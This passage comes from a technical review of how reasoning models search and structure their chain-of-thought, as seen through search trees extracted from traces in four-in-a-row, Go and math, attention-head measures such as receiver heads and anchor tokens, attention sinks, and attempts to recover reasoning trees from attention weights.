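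Chen and colleagues fitted each version separately to 13 of the models, leaving out one with too few usable trees. The myopic version predicted moves better than the full-tree version for all 13, and the fitted γ was always close to zero. Only the myopic version predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree version did on 512. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite for human players.

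All the versions that used the trees still predicted moves better than a baseline that scored every legal move and ignored the trace. The improvement was greatest for models that considered few first moves, since a short list of candidates rules out most of the board.

Two checks mostly support the myopic result. Chen and colleagues simulated players that followed each rule, and for 12 of the 13 models their method recovered the correct rule whichever one the players followed. When they repeated the analysis with a more general scoring function, the fitted γ was again 0 for ten models, but 0.21 for GPT-oss-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.44 for GPT-oss-120B at medium effort. The claim that models ignore deep nodes entirely seems too strong for these three.

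The myopic version can still respond to a loss that is one move away, because the scoring function counts an opponent's open row of three as a threat. This information comes from the position itself, not from a written branch. The full-tree version treats the replies named in the trace as the only ones available. If the model wrote down a weak reply and missed a strong one, minimax would overvalue the first move. Gaps in the written trees may therefore explain some of the full-tree version's poor fit.

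### Removing branches from the trace

Predicting a move from a tree doesn't show that the trace caused the move, so Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again using the remaining text. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final choice. Deleting only those paragraphs changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. The table shows how often the move changed when they also deleted a branch and then restored parts of it. Each cell lists the three models in the same order.

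| Edit to the branch | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of it | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs about the first move only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Restore deeper paragraphs too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The text about the chosen move clearly affects the choice, and nearly all of the effect comes from the paragraphs about the first move. Restoring the paragraphs deeper in the branch made little difference. Even when the whole branch was removed, the models chose the same move on about 40% to 68% of turns, so they could often find it again from the board and the rest of the trace.

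In this experiment, deep search could still have influenced the final choice through the verdicts the model wrote after it. A paragraph such as "So (1, 4) looks strong" names only a first move, so it would count as a first-move paragraph and be restored to the trace with the others. If the model had reached that verdict by looking four plies ahead, the lookahead would have influenced the choice, but deleting it afterwards would change nothing because the verdict would remain. The results therefore show only that the final choice draws little on the deep paragraphs directly.

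Even so, a deep branch can easily have no effect on a decision, so that deleting it would leave the answer unchanged. A model may favour a move from the start and follow its consequences without finding a reason to switch to another. It may also explore a line that begins with a move it would have rejected anyway.

Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might fail to use lookahead that should affect their choice of move. Carrying a value from the end of a branch back to the first move requires the model to keep track of a tree scattered across a long text, and attention may do this poorly. Models may also have learned to look for obvious threats instead of comparing the ends of branches. Their predictions may also be too unreliable to use. If a model tracks the board correctly at each ply with probability 0.9, it has the right position after four plies only about 66% of the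 time. Finally, language models face little pressure to limit computation, so they may keep writing lookahead that doesn't help them.

### Search in Go problems

All of these results come from one simple game. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder game, Go, using problems in which the player must find the move that decides whether a group of stones lives or dies. It also used a language model to extract search trees, and two human experts who checked 300 problems agreed with 93% to 98% of that model's output.

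The open-weight reasoning models' trees had average maximum depths between 3.1 and 5.4 levels. Every branch ends in a verdict, such as a win or a loss, so one of those levels is probably not a move. Depth hardly changed with difficulty, although harder problems have longer solutions. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find the first move without a list of options, its trees averaged 4.8 levels on easy problems and 4.9 on hard ones, while its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 4.4%.

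Breadth alone did not help either. Bai and colleagues ran a classical search program, Monte Carlo tree search, without a neural network to guide it. On the easy problems, its trees also averaged 4.8 levels but had about 7,800 nodes, compared with about 25 for Kimi-K2.5, and it solved only 5.0% of the problems. They conclude that width and depth matter less than whether a model directs its effort to the correct branch. This is compatible with the four-in-a-row result if considering more first moves helps mainly by making it more likely that a good one is among them.

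### Width and depth in frontier models

*Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) reports tree measurements for four newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The developers did not publish the traces it analyzes, which may differ from the models' hidden reasoning.

Luo and colleagues used 80 competition problems that they call "MATH", but this is not the MATH set that Jiang and colleagues used. They adapted LCoT2Tree, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the sketches and match thoughts to steps. Because Astra rarely writes words like "Wait", they split traces into thoughts wherever the model starts to explore, verify or monitor its work, rather than at marker phrases.

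Width here is the largest number of nodes at any one sketch step, and depth is the furthest sketch step that the trace reaches. Depth can differ from the length of the longest path. The egg tree above has a depth of 4, but its longest path has only three arrows because thought C skips step 2.

| Model | Width, median (mean) | Depth, median (mean) | Nodes, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.0 (7.3) | 11.0 (14.9) | 27.0 (41.0) |
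| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 (16.7) | 11.0 (11.2) | 60.0 (65.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0 (30.6) | 12.0 (11.9) | 96.0 (144.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 (44.3) | 13.0 (12.4) | 136.0 (171.4) |

The models' trees differ far more in width than in depth. Astra's median tree has about a fifth as many nodes as Sonnet 5's but is almost as deep. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Astra searches more directly, with less branching and trial and error.

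The width figures support that reading better than the depth figures do. Astra's trees tie for the shallowest by median depth but are the deepest by mean depth, which suggests that some of its traces had unusually long sketches. The size of a step also varies between sketches, so eleven steps in one may cover as much reasoning as five in another. A different judge model could divide the same traces differently.

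Width includes repeated checks as well as new approaches. Every return to a sketch step adds a node, so a model that checks the same calculation five times adds five nodes. Sonnet 5's median width of 28.5 therefore doesn't mean that it considered 28 different approaches.

Luo and colleagues also warn that a model with a smaller tree did not necessarily do less computation internally. On a chemistry problem, Astra added 48, 18 and 36 valence electrons without first writing how many each atom of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen contributes, while Sol and Opus 4.8 wrote out those numbers. Astra may have searched less than the other models or just written down less of its search.

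## Which earlier steps do attention heads focus on?

A search tree extracted from a trace can include only what the model wrote down. Attention weights might reveal connections that the text leaves out, but there are so many weights that researchers have to condense them before looking for structure. A trace of 4,200 tokens gives each head about 8.8 million weights, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the main model in *Thought Anchors*, has 1,920 heads.

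### From token weights to sentence scores

Bogdan and colleagues start from each head's grid of average weights between sentences. For a later sentence q and an earlier sentence k, the entry in the grid is

A(q, k) = [sum of w(i, j) over all tokens i in q and j in k] / [tokens in q × tokens in k]

Suppose q has two tokens and k has four. The first token of q gives the tokens of k weights of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30, and the second gives them 0.01 each. The eight weights add up to 0.40, so A(q, k) is 0.05.

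Averaging stops a sentence from scoring highly just because it is long, but it can also hide a strong link to a single token. The weight of 0.30, for example, might be a link to one result, such as the 36 in "3 × 12 = 36". Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, preserve such links by taking the largest weight that each later token gives to any token of the earlier step. They then average these maximums over the later tokens and over all the heads in a layer. For the single head in the example, this gives (0.30 + 0.01)/2, or 0.155. This method favors longer steps, because they have more chances to contain a token with a large weight.

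The grid has a row for each later sentence and a column for each earlier one, so the cells above the diagonal are empty. Bogdan and colleagues score each sentence by averaging its column, including only rows for sentences at least four later. Without that gap, the scores would mostly reflect the attention every sentence gives to its immediate neighbours. The table shows an invented grid for a seven-sentence trace.

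| Later sentence | Attention to sentence 1 | Attention to sentence 2 | Attention to sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | too close | too close |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | too close |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Column mean | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Sentences 4 to 7 have no score because the trace ends fewer than four sentences after each of them. In a picture of a full grid, a high-scoring sentence appears as a vertical stripe, and Bogdan and colleagues call the column means vertical-attention scores.

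### How to find a receiver head

Attention averaged over all heads is a weak guide to which sentences matter. In a five-day replication project, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz measured average attention in traces about invented criminal cases. Recent sentences received the most attention whether or not they mattered to the verdict. The correlation between a sentence's average attention and its importance, measured by resampling, was only 0.23.

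Bogdan and colleagues instead look for individual heads that single out a few sentences. They compute the vertical-attention scores separately for each head, then measure how concentrated the scores are with a statistic called kurtosis. If a head's scores v have mean m,

kurtosis = [mean of (v − m)⁴] / [mean of (v − m)²]²

The fourth power gives extreme scores most of the influence on kurtosis. Suppose one head gives nine sentences a score of 0.01 and a tenth sentence 0.11. The mean is 0.02, so nine scores are 0.01 below it and one is 0.09 above it. The numerator is 0.00000657 and the denominator is 0.0009², which makes the kurtosis about 8.1. A second head gives five sentences 0.01 and five sentences 0.03. Its mean is also 0.02, but its kurtosis is 1.0, the lowest possible value. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some software subtracts 3 from every result, so it would report 5.1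 and −2.0 for these two heads.

When a share p of the sentences get one high score and the rest get one low score, the formula simplifies to

kurtosis = 1/[p(1 − p)] − 3

Kurtosis doesn't depend on the overall size of the attention scores, so a head can have a high kurtosis even if it gives the trace very little attention in total, as long as most of that attention goes to a few sentences. Kurtosis also rises with the length of the trace. A head that singles out one sentence has a kurtosis of 8.1 in a 10-sentence trace and about 142 in a 144-sentence trace. A model that writes longer traces may seem to have more selective heads for this reason alone.

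Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Kurtosis varies continuously across heads, so researchers have to choose how many to count as receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues average over the top 16 in their main analysis of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and the top 32 in a case study of one of the model's traces.

### Plans, doubts and checks

The main analysis covers 20 traces that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote for ten MATH problems. Some heads were consistently more selective than others. When Bogdan and colleagues split the data in half, the heads' kurtosis values in the two halves correlated at 0.67.

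Receiver heads also tended to select the same sentences. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. The gap is modest, so much of the agreement probably comes from something that affects all heads, such as a sentence's position in the trace.

Bogdan and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the sentences into eight types and compared how much attention each type received from receiver heads. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work received more than sentences that recall a fact or calculate something. Calculations are the most common type, at 32.7% of all sentences, so a type's frequency does not by itself explain how much attention it receives.

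A second distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gave similar results. Plans, doubts and checks each received significantly more attention than facts and calculations (p ≤ 0.01 in all six comparisons), although the differences were harder to see in the plots. For this model, Bogdan and colleagues averaged 64 heads instead of 16 because this made the differences more pronounced. They note that the same types received the most attention with either number, but choosing the number of heads by its results makes this weaker confirmation of the first model's results.

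Their case study applies the method to a single trace, in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first guesses 20, then converts the number to decimal and gets 19, and spends the rest of the trace resolving the conflict. The table lists sentences that received high attention from the receiver heads.

| Sentence | What it does | What the model does next |
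|---|---|---|
| 20 | Announces that it will compute each term | Finds the decimal value |
| 34 | Recalls a formula for the number of binary digits | Applies it and gets 19 |
| 42 | Recalls that the earlier answer was 20 | Concludes that there must be a mistake |
| 46 | Decides to check the calculations | Repeats the decimal conversion |
| 59 | Says that the conversion seems correct | Checks the second half of the calculation |
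| 64 | Returns to the earlier answer of 20 | Looks for the reason the answers differ |

Most of the sentences that receive high attention introduce a stretch of work. Bogdan and colleagues conclude that receiver heads divide the trace into meaningful chunks. However, they drew the chunks around these high-attention sentences, so the match between the two is not independent evidence for their conclusion. A better test would be to have people divide the trace without seeing the attention weights, then compare their boundaries with the high-attention sentences.

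Two later works point to similar patterns in other settings. JeaniceK and colleagues found clear vertical stripes in R1-Distill-Llama-8B's attention during legal reasoning. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) examined attention from the final answer back to the trace. In correct solutions, this attention moved forward through the trace as the model wrote its answer, but stayed concentrated on key points.

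The scores take little compute because the model doesn't have to generate new text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper about making traces less useful for training imitators, uses them to identify the important sentences in traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This assumes that attention identifies importance. *Thought Anchors* gives consistent but weak support for that assumption. The scores correlate positively with resampling importance in 18 of 20 traces, and the average correlation is 0.22.

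### Position, length and training

Bogdan and colleagues explain in an appendix that a sentence's position affects its score in two opposing ways. The first is competition for attention, which favors early sentences because they have few competitors for part of the trace. Early in a trace, there may be only two sentences worth returning to, and each can receive half of the attention. By sentence 100 there may be ten, so each receives about a tenth.

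The second effect is that sentences attend more to nearby text, even beyond the gap of four. In a trace of 120 sentences, everything after sentence 100 is within 20 sentences of it, but text after sentence 20 can be 100 sentences away. This favours late sentences, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

Bogdan and colleagues say that exploratory analyses found no sign that position invalidated their results, and the gap was their only correction for it. Position could still explain part of the difference between sentence types, because the types are not evenly spread through the trace. Checks, for example, tend to come in the second half, where the distance effect would raise their scores. Comparing checks with calculations from the same part of each trace would remove most of this problem.

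If receiver heads are part of how models reason, we might expect reasoning training to strengthen them. Bogdan and colleagues tested this by giving the same traces to a reasoning model and to a base version of Qwen-14B, which had not had that training. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. However, the reasoning model had written the traces, so some of the difference may reflect how familiar each model was with the style of the text. They also found no difference between R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

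*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), a small experiment on a personal blog, compared a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with an ordinary chat model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, on school-level word problems. It defined receiver heads as the top 1% of heads by kurtosis, which gave 12 of 1,152 heads in Qwen and 3 of 272 in Gemma. Because this cut-off fixes the share of receiver heads in advance, the experiment could compare only their locations, which were mostly in the late layers of Qwen and the early layers of Gemma.

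Late layers are closest to the model's output, so a head there could affect the next token directly. But the blog post acknowledges that it did not match trace lengths, and the two models differ in much more than reasoning training. The evidence on location is also inconsistent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Bogdan and colleagues found that kurtosis rose toward the late layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but not of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. JeaniceK and colleagues found most of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's receiver heads in layers 19 to 31, the last 13 of its 32 layers. Differences in subject matter might explain this, or a few very selective late heads might stand out without a general upward trend in kurtosis.

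The evidence so far is mixed on whether models need these heads. Bogdan and colleagues found that disabling 512 of them lowered accuracy more than disabling 512 other heads, but *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads* reports no significant effect in Qwen3-14B.

### Local heads, global heads and anchor tokens

Receiver heads stand out by how narrowly they focus. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, sort heads by how far back they look. They define a head's span as

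span = average over tokens i of [sum over earlier tokens j of w(i, j) × (i − j)]

Suppose a token gives a weight of 0.7 to the token just before it, 0.2 to the one before that, and 0.1 to a token 40 places back. Its contribution to the head's span is (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.1 × 40) = 5.1. Li and colleagues call the heads with the shortest spans local and those with the longest spans global, using, for example, the bottom and top 30%. They then average the attention weights within each group and calculate two measures for every token.

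Windowed average attention distance measures how far back the local heads attend from a token. It uses the same sum as the span, but counts any distance beyond a limit as the limit. With a limit of 10 tokens, which Li and colleagues used in their training experiments, the token in the example scores 0.7 + 0.4 + 1.0, or 2.1. Without a limit, tokens late in the text would tend to score higher just because more text precedes them.

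Future attention influence is the average attention that a token receives through the global heads from later tokens within a fixed range. It resembles the vertical-attention score but applies to single tokens instead of sentences.

The first measure rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern. Within a familiar phrase such as "by the way", the local heads attend only to the last few tokens, which are enough to predict the next one. At the start of a new phrase, they attend to tokens further back. The model's predictions are also less certain at these points. Li and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Entropy averaged 0.36 at the peaks of the sawtooth, compared with 0.24 at random positions.

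The second measure identifies a few tokens that Li and colleagues call anchors, which are often definitions, intermediate results or decision points. Anchors often appear at or just after a peak of the sawtooth. Li and colleagues use "preplan-and-anchor" to describe this sequence, in which the model attends to earlier text, writes an introductory token, and then writes a token to which later text repeatedly attends. In "So the total is 56", for instance, "So" might be the introductory token and "56" the anchor.

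Across 70 questions, 52.5% of anchor peaks coincided with or followed a sawtooth peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance, so the pattern is only a tendency. Anchors also seem to affect the text that follows. When Li and colleagues replaced the token at an anchor and had the model continue, the new text shared fewer words with the original than when they replaced a low-scoring token.

All of these measurements come from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, answering school-level word problems. Reasoning training therefore cannot have produced the sawtooth pattern, although it might strengthen it. The pattern may not be specific to reasoning, because any text made of phrases, such as a recipe or a news story, should produce something like it. Comparing such texts with solutions would show how much of the pattern reflects reasoning.

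Li and colleagues also compared their global heads, chosen for long attention spans, with receiver heads, chosen for high kurtosis. The two groups' peaks coincided 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% expected by chance. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a head that repeatedly attends to a few distant tokens will have both a long span and a high kurtosis.

In the training experiments, "global" influence also covers a short distance, because future attention influence counted only attention from tokens 10 to 100 positions later. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average about 29 tokens per sentence, so 100 tokens is about three and a half sentences. *Thought Anchors* excludes links that short as too local. An anchor token may therefore organize only the next few sentences, while a sentence that receiver heads focus on may attract attention for the rest of the trace.

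### Near and far layers

Dong and Fan looked for differences in function between whole layers. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model, to label the purpose of each step, such as "verify" or "decompose". They then inserted irrelevant steps into traces and used the attention in each layer to decide which steps to remove.

The number of steps removed roughly indicates how far back a layer's attention reaches. If every step attended only to the one before it, a path traced back from the answer would include every step, and none would be removed. Attention to distant steps could let the path skip much of the trace.

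At the same setting, the method removed an average of 5.82 steps when it used layer 0 but 0.41 when it used layer 1. Layers continued to alternate between attending far back and attending nearby up to layer 13. From layer 14 onward, the average was always above 8 steps, with a maximum of 11.06. The layers that attended further back were also better at distinguishing the inserted steps from the original ones. Dong and Fan conclude that early layers alternate between local and global reasoning and later layers mostly attend globally.

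The result shows that attention in late layers covers more distance. It does not establish a hierarchy in which early layers handle the details and late layers the overall plan, because the distant steps may not be plans or main goals. The result is also an average over all the heads in a layer, so a layer with one very selective receiver head and many local heads could look local. Finally, the model's training on labelled steps may have changed its attention, so the alternation might not appear in an ordinary reasoning model.

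### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of attention without contributing useful content. Li and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues with observing that the first tokens of a text are often attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, so the head puts its spare weight on a token where it does little harm.

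Attention sinks can distort the results of all the methods above. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the first token of the text and the other half to the token just before the current one. At position 1,001, its average distance is 500.5 tokens, so it would count as global. But all the useful information it passes on comes from the neighbouring token.

The layer-by-layer result could have the same problem. Dong and Fan treat the question as the first step and take the largest attention weight on any of its tokens. If the question includes an attention sink, a layer that puts its spare attention there will seem to connect every step directly to the question. A path from the answer would then skip most of the trace, and the layer would look global.

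Attention sinks that come before the trace are less likely to affect which heads are identified as receiver heads, because Bogdan and colleagues score only sentences within the trace. A sink in the trace's first sentence would still produce a vertical stripe and raise the head's kurtosis. However, sinks are unlikely to explain the preference for plans, doubts and checks, because these occur throughout the trace. Recalculating kurtosis without the first sentence would show how many heads qualify as receiver heads only because of it.

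### Why a vertical stripe is not a tree

The best-supported result from attention is that some heads repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, many of which introduce or redirect a stretch of work. This is a two-level hierarchy, with the introductory sentences above the work they introduce. In a deeper hierarchy, some introductory sentences would belong under others. The base-16 trace may contain an example. The model writes in sentence 42 that two answers conflict, and in sentence 46 it begins a check to resolve the conflict, so a reader might place sentence 46 under sentence 42.

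Vertical-attention scores cannot confirm that interpretation, because they summarize the attention each sentence receives in a single number. Suppose that two sentences, P and Q, introduce different parts of a calculation. In one head, half of the later sentences give P a weight of 0.04 and Q none, while the other half do the reverse. In another head, every later sentence gives both a weight of 0.02. P and Q score 0.02 in both heads, and if the other sentences' scores also match, the two heads have the same kurtosis. But the later sentences split into a group that attends to P and a group that attends to Q only in the first head. Finding such groups, and any smaller groups inside them, requires the individual rows of the grid, because each score is the average of a whole column.

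## Can a reasoning tree be rebuilt from attention weights?

Researchers tried to recover reasoning trees from attention before reasoning models existed. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) gave language models problems with known reasoning trees and tested whether a simple classifier could recover each tree from the models' attention weights. They call this method MechanisticProbe. The models answered in a single token without writing any reasoning, so each tree shows how statements in the input combine to give the answer, not how the steps of a trace depend on each other.

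### How MechanisticProbe works

The simplest task was to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. Its tree has the k smallest numbers as leaves and the k-th smallest as the root. Hou and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for each k from 1 to 8. They tested a larger model, LLaMA-7B, on school science questions from the ARC dataset and logic problems from ProofWriter. A ProofWriter problem might include "Erin is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are rough" among many irrelevant statements, and ask whether Erin is rough. In the tree, the fact that Erin is cold has height 0 and the rule has height 1.

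A simple classifier cannot handle millions of attention weights. Hou and colleagues therefore keep only the weights from the last input token, from which the model predicts its answer, and average them over the heads in each layer. For GPT-2, this leaves 12 values for each number in the list, one per layer. For LLaMA, they also combine the weights for the tokens in each statement and leave out layers whose attention the model does not need.

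The classifier first identifies which statements are useful for answering the question. It then predicts the height of each useful statement in the tree. Both stages use the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the labelled examples with the most similar attention values and gives the new case their most common label. Because this method trains no weights, it is unlikely to produce a tree that the attention does not contain by solving the reasoning problem itself.

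Some of the classifier's success could still come from chance or from the layout of the input. To correct for this, Hou and colleagues run the same classifier on a model with random, untrained weights and calculate

score = [F1(trained model) − F1(random model)] / [1 − F1(random model)]

Here F1 is the average of the F1 values for each label. For the first stage with k = 2, F1 was 0.9677 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.4860 for the random one. The score is therefore (0.9677 − 0.4860)/(1 − 0.4860) = 0.937, or 93.7 on a scale where 0 is no better than the random model and 100 is perfect. The table shows some of the results.

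| Model and task | Finding useful statements | Finding their heights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning, k = 2 | 5.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning, k = 2 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| GPT-2 after fine-tuning, k = 8 | 78.7 | 93.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 17.3 | 94.4 |
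| LLaMA-7B, ARC, tree of depth 1 | 97.5 | 61.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, ARC, tree of depth 2 | 96.5 | 53.4 |

GPT-2's attention matched the tree only after the model had learned the task. The order of steps across the layers also fits the tree. The k smallest numbers were distinguishable in the first few layers, but the classifier couldn't reliably pick out the k-th smallest until layer 10 of 12.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-2 uses this attention. Some of its heads focus on numbers of a particular size, and others on particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most focused on size lowered accuracy sharply, while removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference. This is good evidence that GPT-2 relies on the size-focused heads, although only for this one artificial task.

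### Small trees with one possible shape

These trees are all shallow, with a depth of at most 1 for GPT-2 and ProofWriter and at most 2 in the ARC results. Hou and colleagues left out deeper ProofWriter problems because a model can often solve them in more than one order. For example, given that Erin is cold, cold people are rough, and rough people are white, a model can first infer that Erin is rough or first combine the two rules.

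The trees also have only one statement at each height above 0, so the heights alone determine the tree. The heights would be enough for the egg problem, where the two multiplications have height 0, the addition has height 1 and the subtraction has height 2. They would not be enough for a full binary tree with four leaves, because it has two nodes at height 1 and the heights don't show which leaves belong to which node.

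Predicting heights in ProofWriter may be easier than it sounds. In a tree of depth 1 like the one about Erin, the statement at height 0 is a fact and the statement at height 1 is a rule, so a classifier could score well if LLaMA only attends differently to facts and rules. Comparing LLaMA with a random model doesn't exclude this explanation, because a random model has not learned to tell facts from rules.

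A tree that is missing from averaged attention may still exist in the model. The fine-tuned LLaMA answered every ProofWriter question correctly, so it must have used at least some of the useful statements, yet the score in the table for finding them among 24 statements was only 17.3. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads can have different functions, which an average ignores, and leave chain-of-thought reasoning to future work.

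### A tree that did not grow

Wang, Medhat and colleagues, students at the University of British Columbia, later tried to extend the idea to reasoning traces. In *Tracing Thought Processes in Large Language Models*, an undated project report that cites work from April 2025, they planned to build a multi-level tree from the attention of a DeepSeek reasoning model. They call the model DeepSeek-R1, but they probably used a distilled version, because they plot 32 heads in its last layer and the full model has more.

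Their method starts from the token that gives the final answer. It averages that token's attention over all the heads in the last layer, then takes the parts of the trace that receive the most attention as the answer's children. These parts can be single tokens or fixed-length windows of tokens. In principle, repeating these steps from each child would produce the lower levels of the tree.

Wang and colleagues found that the answer attended mainly to the beginning and end of the trace, a pattern they call "bookending". For a smaller number of questions, it also attended to particular passages in the middle. When they looked for lower levels, tokens within the trace attended mostly to the tokens immediately before them. They reported no meaningful hierarchy below the first level and limited their trees to the answer and its children.

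An example at the start of their report does have a second level. The question is about a shop that sells 32 apples in the morning and 25 in the afternoon. In the tree, the answer, 57, has the children "in the morning" and "in the afternoon", each with a number and the word "apples" below it. But this tree mostly groups the words of one sentence and doesn't show one reasoning step depending on another.

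Even if the result is right and each part of a trace draws only on the part just before it, the trace can still be a long chain of dependent steps. The project's result is therefore evidence only against branching and nesting, and the strength of that evidence depends on whether the method could have detected them.

### How averaging hides a distant link

Suppose a token in a late step uses a result from 60 steps earlier, and only one of the layer's 32 heads attends to that result. The other 31 heads attend mostly to the previous step. All 32 heads also attend slightly to the trace's first word, "Okay". The table shows how much attention each part of the trace receives; the rest goes to other text.

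| | Previous step | "Okay" | Step 60 places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 31 local heads | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| The one long-range head | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 32 heads | 0.485 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

The distant step receives 30 times as much attention as the previous step in the long-range head, but about a seventeenth as much when attention is averaged across heads. Its average is also lower than that of "Okay", a word with no useful content. A tree built from the largest averages would include the previous step and perhaps "Okay", but not the distant step, which supplied the result.

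In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a real example in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model was simplifying an expression whose correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but dropped the −24 after writing "C is 0", where C stood for the constant term. Averaged over all heads, the tokens in "C is 0" attended mostly to nearby text. However, one head in layer 16 attended strongly to a remark four sentences earlier that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored, giving it about five times the average attention across heads.

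Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the missing r³ term with the constant. This is plausible, but they did not disable the head to see whether the mistake went away. The example does show that averaging across heads can hide a link that spans several sentences and is obvious in a single head.

Other work finds large differences between heads. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) describes heads in Qwen3-8B in which a token attends almost entirely to itself, heads in which many tokens attend to the same earlier one, and heads that help copy a phrase. When Wang and colleagues asked for a random number, head 17 in the last layer attended most strongly to "Okay", while head 28 in the same layer attended more to the conclusion of the trace.

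### Other reasons to doubt the negative result

Looking only at the last layer is another weakness. A token's output from that layer is used only to predict the next token, so the layer's attention shows what the model uses just before it chooses a word, and that choice depends heavily on the preceding few words. The model may have brought in a result from earlier in the trace at a much earlier layer, which last-layer attention can miss.

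Two findings support this explanation. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues found that the ten heads in which the answer attended most to the trace were mainly in layers 8 to 16. Hou and colleagues removed all attention from the top 13 layers of LLaMA-7B for ProofWriter and the top 15 for ARC, and accuracy fell by only about 2%. But the work on receiver heads shows that some heads in late layers attend far back, so combining the heads differently might have revealed distant links even in the last layer.

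The questions were also too easy for a fair test. They included "What color is the sky at night?" and a request for a random number. Adding 32 and 25 takes one step, so a correct dependency graph for the apple problem has hardly anything below the first level. Not finding deep structure in such a trace is weak evidence about whether a 144-sentence trace on a competition problem has it.

Fixed windows can blur any structure in the trace, because a window may end mid-sentence or combine the end of one calculation with the start of the next. Averaging attention over a window can also hide a link to a single number, as averaging over a sentence can.

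Bookending has simpler explanations than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the model relies on its first premises and final deductions. The start of a trace can attract attention because it contains an attention sink, and the end because it is close to the answer. Both effects would persist if the sentences were shuffled, so comparing real and shuffled traces can test these explanations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes this comparison and finds differences of 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, but only 0 to 6 points for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. DeepSeek-R1's attention evidently depends partly on what the trace says, while Qwen3-0.6B's may depend mostly on position.

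A tree that starts from a single answer token also cannot show how attention moves through the trace over the course of the answer. Zhang and colleagues followed attention from every token of the written answer and often found a diagonal path, in which the start of the answer attended to the start of the trace and later parts of the answer attended to later parts of the trace. Some traces had several parallel paths, often starting and ending near words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Zhang and colleagues think these paths correspond to alternative solutions or checks.

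Wang and colleagues also did not change the trace to see whether the parts with high attention affected the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests for effects more directly by deleting one step at a time and measuring how the probability of each later step changes. The project report also gives no count of the questions that showed bookending. Together, these problems make the report's negative result weak evidence about hierarchy in reasoning traces.

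### Following attention over several links

A tree needs indirect links as well as direct ones. If the answer attends to step (3) and step (3) attends to step (1), then step (1) may matter even if the answer never attends to it. One might try to capture this by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, but Hou and colleagues show that the first token then takes over. If every token gives at least a share ε of its attention to the first token in every layer, the first token's share after L layers is at least

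1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

With ε = 0.1 and 32 layers, the share is about 97%, so every token would seem to come almost entirely from the first token.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, avoid multiplying through the layers. Their method, FlowTracer, averages attention over heads and layers and treats each token as a single node. W(i, k) is the weight of the link from an earlier token i to a later token k. FlowTracer then works backwards from the answer and gives each token a value h, which measures how much of its influence can reach the answer:

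h(i) = sum over later tokens k of W(i, k) × h(k)

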